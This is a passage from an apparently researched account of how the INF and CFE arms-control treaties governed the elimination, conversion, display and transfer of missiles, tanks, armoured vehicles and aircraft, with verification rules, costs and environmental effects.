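For the first six months, each side could also destroy up to 100 of its intermediate-range missiles by firing them without warheads. The shorter-range missiles did not qualify. This was an exception to the treaty's ban on flight tests, and the State Department's analysis explains that the accompanying rules were meant to keep the launches from yielding militarily useful data:

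- An inspector identified the type of missile by eye immediately before the launch.
- The missile flew from a designated elimination site to an impact area that its owner already used for that type.
- The owner launched one missile at a time and waited at least six hours before the next.
- Every stage had to ignite.
- Neither side could transmit or recover data from the flight, apart from unencrypted signals needed for safety on the range.
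- Neither side could use the missile as a target for testing an interceptor.

The six-hour gap between launches ruled out practising a mass launch. Every stage had to be ignited, so none could fall to earth with its fuel unburned. The safety signals were unencrypted so that the other side could listen to them and check that they contained only safety data.

A launch still had some benefits under these rules. Even without data from the missile, its owner could see whether it left the launcher and flew. The launch crew also got some practice, though with a weapon that would soon no longer exist.

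The Soviet Union launched 72 SS-20s from Chita and Kansk, two bases in Siberia, according to Harahan. That was about one in nine of its SS-20s. American inspectors observed every launch. The United States launched none of its missiles under this provision.

A report in the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) seems to contradict this. According to the American government figures it cites from July 1988, the two sides had already destroyed about 40 missiles, including 19 Pershing IIs, mainly by launching them. The American firings probably took place before the treaty came into force, when neither side had to follow its procedures yet. Harahan's history dates the first American elimination under the treaty to September.

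### Shelters and other fixed structures

Crews could not take concrete shelters to an elimination site, so they destroyed them where they stood. The INF Treaty's rule for destruction in place covered the launch pad shelters for the Pershing II and the fixed structures in which the Soviet Union kept SS-20 launchers. Crews first demolished or dismantled the upper part and removed it from its foundation, then dug up or blew up the foundation.

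Inspectors did not have to be present for the demolition, but the owner had to leave the ruined foundation visible to satellites for six months, or until inspectors had visited the base to confirm that it had closed. Otherwise, the owner could have covered the spot with soil or a new building before anyone checked it.

A shelter, like a missile silo, was easy to check by satellite. An analyst who had its coordinates from the MOU could compare images from before and after its destruction. This would not have worked for a motor case crushed indoors.

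The rules were least strict for the fuel storage tanks at the SS-4 launch sites, which their owner had to remove but did not have to cut up. The owner did have to cut the tanks inside the missiles into two pieces.

The protocol also covered accidents. If a missile was missing or had burned in a fire, its owner had 48 hours to report the type, the likely location and the circumstances. The other side could then inspect the exact spot. This made it harder to hide a missile and report it as lost, though an inspection would have been of little use if the supposed accident had left no wreckage.

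### What the owners could keep

The INF Treaty let both sides keep the most dangerous contents of a missile's front section. Inspectors saw crushed SS-20 re-entry vehicles, but Soviet technicians had already removed the nuclear explosives.

Critics attacked this exemption before the Senate approved the treaty. Jesse Helms, the senior Republican on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, complained that the treaty spared "the part of the nuclear weapon that kills people and destroys property". He warned that the Soviet Union might aim the same warheads at the United States. Time's *Missiles INF Faces a Final Hurdle* (1988) noted that this was an unusual argument from a conservative trying to slow the treaty.

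The question also caused confusion that January in a debate between Republican presidential candidates, which the environmental scientist Donella Meadows (1988) described in a newspaper column. Bush had spoken of removing 1,600 Soviet warheads in exchange for 400 American ones. Pat Robertson objected that the treaty would not remove a single warhead, and that the Soviet Union could mount the SS-20's warheads on the SS-25. Alexander Haig, a former secretary of state, agreed that the warheads would go back into national stockpiles.

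Meadows then called the Center for Defense Information, a research group in Washington, where two retired admirals said Haig had left out that the United States could reuse its warheads too. They said it would probably rework those from the Pershings for submarine-launched or intercontinental missiles. A Soviet officer at Saryozek told reporters that the nuclear charges from the SS-12s would serve only peaceful purposes, but the treaty did not require this and inspectors had no way to check it.

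The Reagan administration replied that the United States had itself insisted on the exemption. Officials told the Senate that the country needed to guard against a shortage of nuclear material, and that Soviet inspectors would have learned too much about American designs by watching workers take warheads apart.

The State Department also argued in its analysis that destroying warheads and guidance parts would have been pointless unless the treaty banned making new ones, and that such a ban would have been extremely hard to verify because warheads are so small. The treaty did ban making new missiles, so destroying the old ones had a lasting effect.

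Supporters could also argue that a stored warhead cannot threaten a distant city without a missile to carry it. That argument did not answer Robertson's point, because both sides had other missiles and could adapt the warheads to fit them.

The general leniency towards parts from the front of the missile had one small exception, which concerned West Germany's Pershing IAs. West Germany owned these missiles, but the United States held their warheads. The American government refused to include an ally's weapons in the treaty, but West Germany promised to dismantle them once the two superpowers had destroyed theirs. The protocol therefore required both sides to finish destroying their missiles 15 days before the final deadline. The United States would use those last days to bring home the re-entry vehicles for the German missiles and crush them, again without the nuclear devices.

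### Why the two sides chose different methods

The design of a weapon partly determined how it was destroyed. Solid fuel had to be burned or blown up, while workers could cut up an empty fuel tank or an airframe. But the Pershing II and SS-20 both used solid fuel, and the protocol let either side use fire or explosives.

Static firing suited the United States because Longhorn had made Pershing motors and already had firing stands. It also produced fewer emissions than burning the motors in an open pit, which the Army had first planned to do. Static firing still needed permits from the Texas authorities, and in Colorado the state health department had to decide whether the exhaust was safe before regular burns could begin at Pueblo.

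The Soviet Union had more missiles to destroy than the United States and less time for each, especially for the shorter-range types, which had an earlier deadline. The Federation of American Scientists says this workload is why the Soviet Union had begun work at seven of its eight sites by the end of August 1988. Explosives probably helped it keep up, because one crew could blow up three SS-20s in a day, while firing their six stages on a single stand would have taken six separate firings. The Soviet Union also had remote test ranges where it could set off large explosions.

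Launching was even faster for the owner because it left no motor case to crush. It also meant that missiles based in Siberia did not have to travel to Kapustin Yar. But the right to launch expired after six months, and each missile needed a working launcher and a clear flight path to the impact area.

### Smoke and contaminated ground

Regulators were worried enough about the exhaust from the American burns to measure it. Colorado officials set out about 50 air monitors across the plains around Pueblo for the trial there. Harahan notes that weather continued to limit the schedule at Pueblo after the eliminations began. Texas state officials attended the first firings at Longhorn.

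Longhorn later needed an extensive clean-up, but most of the known causes predate the treaty. The EPA, the US environmental regulator, put the plant on its list of the country's most contaminated sites in 1990, during the Pershing eliminations. The agency includes the destruction of INF missiles among the plant's past activities, along with decades of making TNT, flares and rocket motors.

According to a separate EPA description of the site, workers had buried or dumped TNT waste there between 1942 and 1944 and had burned flammable waste in the open since the early 1950s. From 1972 to 1984, the plant discharged waste containing arsenic, lead and other pollutants into an unlined pond, at an estimated 60,000 litres a day.

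Clean-up crews also found perchlorate, an ingredient of solid rocket fuel, in the groundwater. The Pershing burns may have added some, but the plant had been making rocket motors since the 1950s, so finding perchlorate does not show that static firing caused the pollution.

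## How tanks, armoured vehicles and guns were cut, smashed and crushed

The INF Treaty gave separate instructions for each type of missile. The CFE Treaty covered too many models for that. *Verification of the CFE Treaty* (Koulik and Kokoski, 1991) counts 24 types of tank and about 100 types of artillery piece on the treaty's lists. The negotiators therefore wrote one set of rules for each category of weapon in an annex, the Protocol on Reduction.

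States had to reduce weapons "so as to preclude their further use or restoration for military purposes", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Reduction of Conventional Armaments and Equipment*. They could use any tools. A US government commentary, the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol*, explains that a crew could use plastic explosive or TNT, as long as the damage met the standard.

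The general standard mattered most when someone doubted that a state had followed the detailed rules. Otherwise, a state met its obligation by carrying out one of the listed procedures, so the position and length of each cut were important.

### One tank, cut by cut

The commentary says the rules for tanks aimed to remove firepower, mobility and armour protection. A crew that chose "severing", or cutting, worked through the tank as follows:

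1. **Stripping.** The crew took out the special equipment in the hull that served the weapons, then lifted off the turret.
2. **Breech.** They welded the breech block, which opens and closes the gun, to the heavy ring around it in at least two places. Alternatively, they cut through one side of the ring lengthwise. A welded breech cannot open to take a shell, and a cut ring cannot withstand the pressure of firing.
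3. **Gun tube.** They cut the tube in two no more than 100 millimetres from the breech ring. A cut near the muzzle would have left a shorter gun that could still fire.
4. **Trunnion.** They cut through one of the two trunnions and its mount in the turret, which left the gun with support on only one side.
5. **Turret ring.** They cut two sections out of the hull around the opening where the turret sits, one at the front and one at the rear. Each section spanned at least 60 degrees and was at least 200 millimetres deep, so the opening lost at least a third of its rim. The turret could no longer rotate on it.
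6. **Final drives.** They cut a section from each side of the hull, including the hole for the final drive, the gearing that passes the engine's power to the track. Without these holes, there was nowhere to mount a new final drive.

A later decision of the Joint Consultative Group (1995), on weapons that were already wrecks, describes damage intended to leave the gun unable to fire, the turret unable to turn and the hull unable to hold a final drive or engine.

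The protocol made spare parts much less useful, though it did not compare the cost of repairing a part with the cost of replacing it. The commentary explains that some artillery guns have replaceable tubes, so an army could have restored a weapon by fitting a spare tube to an intact breech. The crew therefore had to ruin both the tube and the breech.

The same reasoning applies to the rest of the tank. An army with a spare gun could not mount it in a turret that had lost a trunnion mount. If it also had a spare turret, it still needed a hull with an intact turret ring. To repair the hull, a workshop would have had to weld in thick steel, align it precisely enough for a turret to rotate and make it strong enough to absorb the gun's recoil. Building a new hull would probably have been cheaper.

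### Explosives, presses and wrecking balls

A state could choose a different method for each tank. To blow one up, a crew opened the hatches to let the blast out and placed four charges: one in the gun tube beside the trunnions, one inside the turret near the gun mounting, and one each on the outside and inside of the same hull wall. The outer charge went between two specified road wheels, away from welds and escape hatches. This placement was probably meant to crack the armour itself rather than open a seam that a workshop could weld shut.

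The crew had to fire all the charges at once. The explosion had to crack and distort the hull and turret, split the gun tube and leave the gun mount unable to hold another gun. It also had to tear off, fuse or deform the breech block and destroy the mounting of at least one road wheel.

"Deformation", or crushing, replaced only the cuts around the turret opening and the final drives. The crew still had to remove the turret, disable the breech, cut the gun tube close to the ring and cut a trunnion. They then pressed the hull and turret until each was at least 20 percent narrower.

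To smash a tank, which required no cuts, a crew dropped a heavy steel ball, or something equivalent, on it until the hull had cracked in at least three separate places and the turret in at least one. The blows also had to disable a trunnion and its mount, visibly deform the breech ring, and crack or bend the gun tube.

Inspectors could check most of these results by eye or with a tape measure. Cracks were easier to dispute because the protocol set no minimum length or depth. The rules for smashing also did not require any specific damage to the drive, so whether the tank could still move depended on what the ball had done to the hull.

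### Lighter vehicles, guns and aircraft

The table shows how the 1990 rules changed for other weapons.

| Weapon | What a crew had to cut | Other permitted methods |
|---|---|---|
| Armoured personnel carrier | Final-drive openings on both sides (tracked) or front-wheel gearbox mountings (wheeled) | Explosives, smashing |
| Infantry fighting vehicle, heavy armament combat vehicle | The same, plus gun, trunnion and turret ring, much as for a tank | Explosives, smashing |
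| Towed gun | Breech, tube, left trunnion and its mounting; trails in half | Explosives |
| Mortar, not self-propelled | Tube, breech if any, left trunnion and its mounting; base plate in half | Explosives, bending |
| Self-propelled gun | Breech, tube, left trunnion and its mount; final-drive openings on both sides | Explosives, smashing |
| Rocket launcher | Tubes or rails, their bases and the elevating gear, in half away from assembly joints | Explosives, bending |
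| Combat aircraft | Fuselage into three parts, ahead of the cockpit and through the central wing section | Compression by 30 percent, use as a target drone |
| Attack helicopter | Tail boom; at least two transmission mounts, which the crew could also fuse or deform | Explosives, compression by 30 percent |

Personnel carriers had the shortest list because many carry only a machine gun. The owner could keep any machine gun under 20 mm, along with the turret if it held nothing heavier.

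Crews had to close the hatches of an armoured combat vehicle before blowing it up, whereas on a tank they had to open them. The explosion had to split the sides and top of the vehicle's hull, and closing the hatches probably helped by trapping the blast inside the thin armour.

The rules for smashing these vehicles had a gap because they required specific damage to the gun only on heavy armament combat vehicles. For an infantry fighting vehicle, they required three cracks in the hull and one in the turret but did not mention the cannon.

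On a towed gun, the crew also had to destroy the trails, the long legs that brace the weapon against the ground when it fires. They had to cut the left trunnion, whereas on a tank they could cut either one. Because every gun lost the same trunnion, it was harder to build a working gun from two wrecked ones.

For aircraft, crews had to cut or compress only the fuselage. Cuts had to avoid assembly joints, as many cuts on INF missiles did. Compression had to reduce the fuselage's height, width or length by at least 30 percent. Helicopters also lost the mounts for the transmission, which drives the rotor, so reattaching the tail alone would not make them fly.

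Each state could also shoot down up to 200 old combat aircraft as target drones. According to the commentary, the negotiators could not agree to let inspectors watch this, so they capped the number and required evidence. The state had to tell the others the type of aircraft and where it was destroyed, then send documents such as an investigation report within 90 days. If the shot missed and the drone blew itself up, the aircraft still counted as destroyed.

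### Torches, a wrecking ball and failed experiments

Most states cut up their weapons with torches, according to a Federation of American Scientists account of the reductions. At Buccino in southern Italy, contractors destroyed 632 surplus American M-47 tanks between January and November 1993, and Russian inspectors came to examine the severed guns. The Independent's *Russian troops cut up weaponry* reported that Russian troops at Wünsdorf in eastern Germany began destroying more than 2,000 armoured vehicles while NATO soldiers watched.

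Poland smashed much of its equipment by dropping an eight-ton steel ball from a crane. The pad underneath was the difficult part. Colonel Stanislaw Malinowski, who directed the Polish Verification Center, said an ordinary surface broke up after three or four drops. Poland made its pad from a special material, which it patented.

The protocol offered four ways to destroy a tank, and in practice states relied on cutting and smashing. NATO states tested explosives, hoping for a cheap and effective technique, but the results were poor. Pressing worked when technicians first heated the equipment to soften the metal, but it cost too much.

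Commercial scrapyards also did some of this work. One yard, which opened in 1991 at Rockensußra in Germany, had scrapped about 16,000 military vehicles by 2016, including more than 1,800 battle tanks, according to Krauss-Maffei Wegmann (2016), the tank manufacturer that had just bought it. Many of these vehicles were not CFE reductions, because the yard was still working two decades after the treaty's deadline.

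### Cheaper procedures

In August 1992, a month after the treaty took effect, a Ukrainian deputy defence minister said publicly that destroying T-54 tanks was too expensive, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Cost of TLE Reductions*. That December, Germany, Russia and Belarus joined Ukraine in asking the JCG for cheaper destruction methods.

The protocol already allowed states to propose new destruction procedures. Some states with many weapons to destroy had obtained this right during the negotiations because they worried that the agreed procedures might prove burdensome. The JCG had to approve each new procedure, which was meant to ensure that it still ruled out military use.

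In April 1993, Russia invited the other states to a demonstration at a base outside St Petersburg. Russian warrant officers showed that disabling the drive on one side made a tank militarily useless, and that partial cuts were enough to disable the gun barrel and turret ring. *Nations' Treaty Compliance and U.S. Cost Control* (1993), a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), credits the new methods to Russia, Ukraine and Romania. The three countries said the methods would save time and money.

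The Joint Consultative Group (1993) approved the additional procedures on 11 May. The table compares them with the original rules for cutting up a tank.

| Part | 1990 rule | Alternatives from May 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| Breech | Weld it shut in two places or cut one side of the ring | Weld the wedge that closes the breech in two places, or cut a slot along at least half of one side of the block |
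| Gun tube | Cut through within 100 mm of the breech ring | Cut through within 200 mm, or cut a slot at least 150 mm long within 1,000 mm |
| Trunnion | Cut one and its mount | No change |
| Turret ring | Remove two 60-degree sections | Remove one section, or cut away the hull deck from the front plate to the back of the turret opening |
| Final drives | Cut out the openings on both sides | Cut out one opening, or remove a middle portion at least 800 mm long and leave the hull in at least three major sections |

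A crew could now cut two sections out of the hull instead of four. The tank was still useless in that state. Only one track could drive it, so it could do little more than turn in circles, and its turret had lost a sixth of the rim that supported it. A slot in the gun tube would have let out the gas that pushes the shell.

The new rules did make restoration easier. A workshop now had to rebuild only one final-drive mounting instead of two, and less of the turret ring. It still had to deal with the ruined breech and the missing trunnion mount, so fitting a new gun tube was not enough.

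The JCG also simplified the rules for explosives. Crews no longer had to place charges at specified points or fire them all at once, and they could blow up the hull, turret and gun separately. They had to destroy the area where the engine was mounted instead of a road wheel mounting. The original rules had prescribed the technique as well as the damage, so these changes brought the rules closer to the protocol's principle.

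States received similar concessions for armoured combat vehicles, which they could now crush. A crew had to squeeze the hull at three or more points until it was at least 20 percent lower or narrower at each. If the vehicle had a gun, they also had to crush the turret and breech, bend the gun tube and cut a trunnion.

On 29 June 1993, the Joint Consultative Group (1993) approved a German proposal to feed whole armoured combat vehicles into a large cutting machine, nicknamed the "cheese slicer". No piece could measure more than 50 by 50 by 100 centimetres. Nobody could rebuild a vehicle from these pieces, but inspectors could not easily identify the vehicle from them either. The other states gave up their right to record serial numbers after the cutting, and inspectors could watch the machine continuously instead.

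In March of the following year, the Joint Consultative Group (1994) extended smashing to towed guns and to mortars without their own vehicles. In May, a second decision by the Joint Consultative Group (1994) let crews cut a gun tube up to two metres from the breech ring, twenty times the original distance. Such a cut could leave a long stump of barrel, so the damage to the breech became more important. States could still use the original procedures.

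The decision of July 1995, four months before the final deadline, covered weapons that were derelict or had been wrecked by combat or another unexpected event. A state could remove them from its count if inspectors agreed that the damage was irreversible and as severe as an approved procedure would have caused. If the inspectors were not satisfied, the state could damage the weapon further while they were there.

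Each state could use this procedure for up to 300 tanks, armoured combat vehicles and artillery pieces and 45 aircraft and helicopters, or for two percent of its total permitted holdings if that was greater. Neglect alone did not meet the protocol's requirements. Russia argued in 1995 that weather had made its tanks east of the Urals useless, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Destruction Commitments East of the Urals*, but the protocol's procedures did not apply there.

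### The right to keep parts

A state could keep any part that the protocol did not list for destruction. It had to present a tank's listed parts as a single assembled item, but it could keep the engine, gearbox, tracks and radios. It also had to remove the special equipment that operated the weapons, but it did not have to destroy that equipment.

The owner of a combat aircraft could keep the engines, radar and everything else except the fuselage. The wings were exempt because several states insisted on salvaging them, according to the commentary published by the Federation of American Scientists.

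Salvage helped pay for the destruction. Renner (1996), in *Cost of Disarmament*, reports that Spain spent 610 million pesetas on reductions between 1992 and 1994 and earned about 2 billion from reused materials. The Czech Republic apparently covered its costs by selling scrap.

The parts also had some military value. The Rockensußra yard sold many engines as spares, according to StrategyPage's *Peace Time* (2009). An army that saved the engines from the tanks it destroyed could keep more of its remaining tanks of the same type running. The drop in tank numbers therefore somewhat overstated the loss of usable strength, though this mattered less for obsolete models that an army was retiring altogether.

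Turning the parts back into extra tanks would have been much harder. An army would have needed new hulls, turrets and guns, because the negotiators had barred states from reusing the listed parts in new treaty-limited weapons. A state could legally build a new tank around an old engine, but that tank would have counted towards its ceiling. A state planning to build tanks in secret would have benefited from salvaged engines, but would still have needed a factory to make the armour and guns.

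The exemption was more generous for aircraft, since engines and radar make up much of a modern combat aircraft's value. An air force could use them to replace worn-out ones in another aircraft of the same type. But it could not fly them without a fuselage, which was also the part inspectors could most easily count and measure.

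## Conversion, display and other ways to avoid the scrapyard

The CFE Treaty let each state remove some surplus weapons from its count without scrapping them. A state could convert a tank into a bulldozer, display it outside a museum or use it as a target on a firing range. The treaty capped each option, and the state usually had to disable the weapon first at a reduction site, where inspectors could watch.

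### From tank to bulldozer

The Soviet Union was the main supporter of converting weapons to civilian use, according to the American government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Reduction*. The protocol, as published by the Federation of American Scientists, allowed only nine types of vehicle to be converted. Six were tanks: the Soviet T-54, T-55, T-62, T-64 and T-72 and the West German Leopard 1. The others were the BMP-1 infantry fighting vehicle and two wheeled personnel carriers, the BTR-60 and OT-64.

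The protocol also listed 14 permitted uses, including bulldozers, cranes, fire engines, ambulances, quarry vehicles, heavy tractors, mineral crushers and machines for cleaning up oil spills. The Joint Consultative Group (JCG) could add vehicles or uses without asking national parliaments to ratify the change.

According to the commentary, armies also use bulldozers and ambulances, but the negotiators clearly understood the list as civilian. The protocol barred states from placing converted vehicles in service with their conventional armed forces.

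Converting a tank took six steps:

1. When the treaty took effect, the state announced how many tanks and armoured combat vehicles (ACVs) it planned to convert.
2. At least 15 days before starting work, it told the other states the number and types of vehicles, the start and completion dates and the intended civilian use.
3. At a reduction site, a crew removed the turret and the equipment that operated the weapons. They disabled the breech, gun tube and one trunnion, as they would have on a tank they were cutting up.
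4. They cut away the top of the hull from the front to the middle of the turret opening. The cut also removed the upper 200 millimetres of the sides (100 on a T-64 or T-72) and at least the upper third of the glacis, the sloping armour plate at the front.
5. The state reported that it had finished this work, and the tank left the count.
6. A workshop built the civilian vehicle. Inspectors could not watch this stage, but they could examine the result.

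The cut through the hull replaced the cuts around the final drives, so the vehicle could still move. It removed the front half of the turret ring, while the ordinary destruction procedure removed only a third. It also opened the front of the hull, where a builder could fit a cab or machinery.

On an armoured combat vehicle, the crew cut off the roof of the troop compartment and the upper 300 millimetres of its sides. On a BMP-1, they also removed the turret and disabled the gun.

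### Credit for a half-finished vehicle

A tank counted as reduced after step five, before it was ready for civilian use. According to the commentary, the Soviet Union argued for this rule so that it could meet its reduction targets within 40 months. Otherwise, a delay in a civilian workshop could have put the country in breach of the treaty.

As safeguards, the state had to keep reporting each half-finished vehicle in its regular data exchanges, and had to destroy the vehicle by an approved procedure if it gave up on the conversion. Article VIII of the treaty gave states until the end of the 40 months, in November 1995, to finish converting tanks, and two more years for ACVs.

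Inspectors could watch the disabling work without using up a quota, and the host could not refuse them. Checks on converted vehicles were more limited, because no state had to accept more than ten a year. One inspection could cover many vehicles if they were in the same place, but vehicles such as bulldozers and fire engines are most useful when spread across many places.

### How many vehicles a state could convert

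The cap on conversions was a percentage of the number of weapons a state could keep (its "maximum level for holdings"), not of the larger stock it had in 1990. The cap was 5.7 percent for tanks, up to 750 vehicles, and 15 percent for armoured combat vehicles, up to 3,000. If the percentage came to fewer than 150 vehicles, the state could convert 150.

As a formula, with M as the maximum level:

- Tanks: the greater of 150 and the smaller of 0.057 × M and 750
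- ACVs: the greater of 150 and the smaller of 0.15 × M and 3,000

The table applies these rules to the Soviet Union and Bulgaria. The Soviet reduction liabilities come from *Reduction Years*, a history of the treaty's implementation, and the Bulgarian maximum levels come from the Federation of American Scientists.

| Weapons | Maximum level | Percentage of maximum level | Conversion cap | Number to remove |
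|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet tanks | 13,150 | 749 | 749 | 7,575 |
| Soviet ACVs | 20,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 9,890 |
| Bulgarian tanks | 1,475 | 84 | 150 | 941 |
| Bulgarian ACVs | 2,000 | 300 | 300 | 10 |

The Soviet Union could therefore convert about a tenth of its surplus tanks and almost a third of its surplus ACVs. Bulgaria gained from the minimum of 150 for tanks, but could use little of its ACV allowance because it had only ten ACVs to remove.

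The negotiators probably chose 5.7 percent to suit the Soviet Union, since 750 tanks is almost exactly that share of the Soviet ceiling of 13,150. The six Warsaw Pact governments had divided up their side's ceilings in the *Agreement on Maximum Levels for Holdings of Conventional Arms and Equipment* (1990), concluded in Budapest 16 days before the CFE Treaty was signed.

### Little demand for old tanks

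States converted some vehicles, but destruction was the main method. Wallner (1997), in *The Implementation of Conventional Arms Control Agreements*, reports that states had removed 18,295 tanks and 17,435 ACVs by 17 November 1995, but does not separate converted vehicles from destroyed ones. If the Soviet successor states had converted all 3,749 vehicles in the Soviet allowance, those would have made up only about a tenth of the combined total.

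Converting weapons to civilian use made poor economic sense. In *Coping with Surplus Weapons* (1995), Bowers, Laurance and colleagues call civilian reuse the most constructive way to deal with surplus weapons, but limited in scope. Their examples of reusable equipment are radar, satellites, helicopters and trucks. They explain that military equipment has to meet demanding performance requirements, which make it inefficient, and therefore costly, in civilian work.

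Even after conversion, a tank is poorly suited to civilian work. Its engine and tracks have to move tens of tonnes of armour across rough ground, and most of that armour stays on the hull. A quarry company using one would have had to pay for the extra fuel and find parts for a military engine, when it could buy a machine made for the job.

Owners could also make money from a surplus tank by selling its steel as scrap, as the Czech Republic did, or by trying to sell the tank intact. In February 1995 Belarus suspended its reductions and, according to Wallner, said it would rather sell its surplus tanks than pay to destroy them.

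Events east of the Urals also suggest that few people wanted converted tanks. In 1991 the Soviet Union promised to destroy or convert 14,500 of the weapons it had moved there, including 6,000 tanks and 1,500 ACVs. The protocol's caps on conversion did not apply there, but Russia, which inherited the promise, had met only about a third of it by the end-of-1995 deadline and complained repeatedly about the cost.

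In May 1996 the other states accepted a new deadline of 2000 and a much cheaper method. Russia could leave tanks and ACVs outside to decay and then display them with hatches and engine covers open. According to the Federation of American Scientists, foreign experts could come at their own expense to examine the vehicles before Russia scrapped them. If civilian buyers had wanted the vehicles, Russia would have had less reason to let thousands of them rust, although it may also have lacked the money to convert them.

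### Museums, firing ranges and classrooms

The table lists the protocol's smaller routes, with the cap for each and, where a route was open to tanks, how many the Soviet Union could have removed that way. The percentages are again shares of the maximum level.

| Route | Weapons | Cap for each state | Soviet tanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static display | All five categories | 1 percent or 8 items, whichever was greater | 131 |
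| Ground targets | Tanks, ACVs, self-propelled artillery | 2.5 percent of tanks and of ACVs; 50 artillery pieces | 328 |
| Accidental loss | All five categories | 1.5 percent | 197 |
| Ground instruction | Combat aircraft, attack helicopters | 5 percent | None |
| Target drones | Combat aircraft | 200 aircraft | None |

To prepare a tank for display, a crew made the fuel tanks unable to hold fuel. They then either removed the engine and transmission and damaged the mounts, or filled the engine compartment with concrete or resin. They also welded the mechanisms that raised and turned the gun. If the gun moved on gears, they cut three teeth off each side of the small driving gear, so that the gun would not move properly even if someone broke the weld.

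These rules left a large gun's barrel and breech intact, so the tank still looked presentable. States had to fill the barrels of smaller weapons with concrete or resin to within 100 millimetres of the muzzle. Each state could also keep two working examples of every listed type for museums or similar sites. Weapons already on display when the states signed the treaty did not count towards any limit.

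A tank used as a ground target needed more severe damage. The crew disabled the breech, cut one trunnion and its mount, and cut out both final-drive openings. They could leave the gun tube and turret in place, so the target still looked like a tank. These cuts were enough to remove the tank from the count, so the protocol did not require anyone to shoot at it.

Air forces use old aircraft to train mechanics on the ground. An owner could prepare a combat aircraft for this in one of three ways:

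- Cut the fuselage in two through the central wing area.
- Remove the engines and ruin their mountings, then fill the fuel tanks with a material that sets hard, or remove the tanks and ruin their mountings too.
- Remove all the weapons equipment and the tail fin, ruin the fin's mountings and fill all but one fuel tank.

The last option left the engines in place and one fuel tank usable, presumably so that trainees could practise running the engines. The aircraft could not fly safely without a fin. For a helicopter, the crew only had to cut off the tail.

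Because of these caps, most surplus tanks had to be destroyed. If the Soviet Union had survived, it could have removed at most 1,405 tanks through conversion and the smaller routes combined, and it would still have had to destroy more than 6,000.

The terms for aircraft were much easier. A state with the maximum of 5,150 combat aircraft could have removed 585 through display, instruction, target drones and accidents, and another 550 by disarming trainers. The Soviet Union had to remove 1,461 aircraft, so on paper it could have removed more than three-quarters of them without cutting or crushing them.

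### Claiming an accident

All the states agreed to give credit for losses in ordinary training, such as crashed aircraft and burned vehicles. The owner had seven days to report the type of weapon, the date, the approximate place and the circumstances. It then had 90 days to send documents, such as an investigation report. If another state raised doubts, the weapon continued to be counted until the states resolved them.

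States did not have to send photographs of equipment lost in accidents. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Reduction* explains that many aircraft crash into the sea, where nobody can photograph the wreck. This made accidents one of the least verified routes, which is a good reason for the low cap. Accidents were also the only reductions for which states could claim credit before the treaty took effect.

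The seven-day limit caused disputes. By late 1993, according to the GAO, two countries had reported plane crashes late and argued that the losses should still count. Armenia and Azerbaijan, which were at war, wanted credit for weapons destroyed in combat, but the treaty did not allow for battlefield losses until the JCG approved its procedure for wrecks in 1995.

The INF Treaty did not cap the number of accidental losses a side could claim. A cap was less necessary because each side had to report a loss within 48 hours and the other could inspect the place where it happened.

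### The missile carriers that survived

The INF Treaty's procedures left the Soviet Union with many working heavy vehicles, although the treaty had no list of civilian uses. Under the *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Elimination of the Missile Systems*, Soviet crews removed the launching or loading equipment and the supports from each launcher and missile transporter, then cut a short section off the chassis behind the rear axle.

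| Missile carried | Minimum length removed from launcher and transporter |
|---|---|
| SS-20 | 0.78 metres |
| SS-23 | 0.85 metres |
| SS-12 | 1.10 metres |

Cutting off the rear of the frame made sense because a mobile missile tips upright at the back of its launcher. Without that section and the levelling supports, the vehicle could no longer steady a missile for launch. But it kept its engine, cab and axles, so its owner could use it to haul civilian loads. The transporter for the older SS-4 lost only its mountings and supports.

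Cutting the American launcher chassis in half destroyed only trailers. The trucks that pulled them were not on the treaty's list, so the Army and Air Force could keep them.

The INF protocol did not require the Soviet Union to report what it did with the surviving vehicles, and it set no limit on their number. To rebuild a launcher, the army would have had to replace the rear frame, the supports and the whole erecting mechanism, and would then have needed a banned missile to load. The rebuilt launcher would also have been illegal, whereas a rebuilt tank was legal under the CFE treaty as long as its owner reported it and stayed under the ceiling.

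Each side could also put up to 15 missiles, 15 launch canisters and 15 launchers on static display. It had to remove the propellant and disable the launcher's erecting mechanism, then tell the other side where the items would be. Inspectors had 60 days from that notice to visit. Unlike the CFE Treaty, the INF Treaty did not let museums keep working examples.

### The case for and against conversion

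Conversion was probably worth more politically than economically. It was usually defended as a way to save something of value, but the weak demand for old tanks suggests that it saved little. The Soviet Union had by far the most weapons to remove, and conversion let its leaders present part of the loss as a gain for the civilian economy. Early credit for partly converted vehicles also made the deadlines easier to accept.

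The main objection to conversion was that the owner might turn the vehicle back into a tank. The owner would have needed another turret and gun, and would have had to rebuild the front armour and half of the turret ring. Restoring the hull of a tank that had been cut up would have taken about as much work. But a scrapped hull is usually melted down, while a converted one could stay in working order for decades.

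The caps limited how much a state could gain by cheating, because they were based on the number of tanks it could keep. If the Soviet Union had secretly rebuilt every tank it was allowed to convert, it would have exceeded its tank limit by less than 6 percent. The possible excess was larger for ACVs, at 15 percent, and for Bulgaria's tanks, at about 10 percent.

Conversion also made more work for inspectors. They could finish with a destroyed tank in one visit, but a converted one needed a second visit and had to be listed in the data exchanges until the work was complete. The right to inspect finished conversions expired in November 1997, 24 months after the reduction period ended. After that, inspectors had no specific right to check that a bulldozer made from a tank was still a bulldozer, even though it could stay in use for years.

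## Giving surplus weapons to allies

Countries could convert or display only a small share of their surplus tanks. NATO's wealthier members could dispose of more by giving their newer surplus weapons to allies, which then retired their own older ones to stay under their ceilings. Officials called this "cascading".

The CFE Treaty allowed cascading, the transfer of surplus weapons to allies, because its negotiators wanted to balance two groups of states. An American tank counted once towards NATO's ceiling of 20,000 whether it was in Germany or Turkey, so moving it between them did not change the balance with the East. Each state also had its own maximum, but according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, it could raise that maximum if another state in its group formally lowered its own by the same number in the same weapons category.

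### The arithmetic of one transfer

Suppose one ally has 1,000 tanks but a maximum of 900, so its reduction liability (the number it must remove from the count) is 100. A second ally has 500 older tanks and a maximum of 500.

| Stage | Donor's tanks | Donor's liability | Recipient's tanks | Recipient's liability | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the transfer | 1,000 | 100 | 500 | 0 | 1,500 |
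| After the donor hands over 100 tanks | 900 | 0 | 600 | 100 | 1,500 |
| After the recipient scraps 100 old tanks | 900 | 0 | 500 | 0 | 1,400 |

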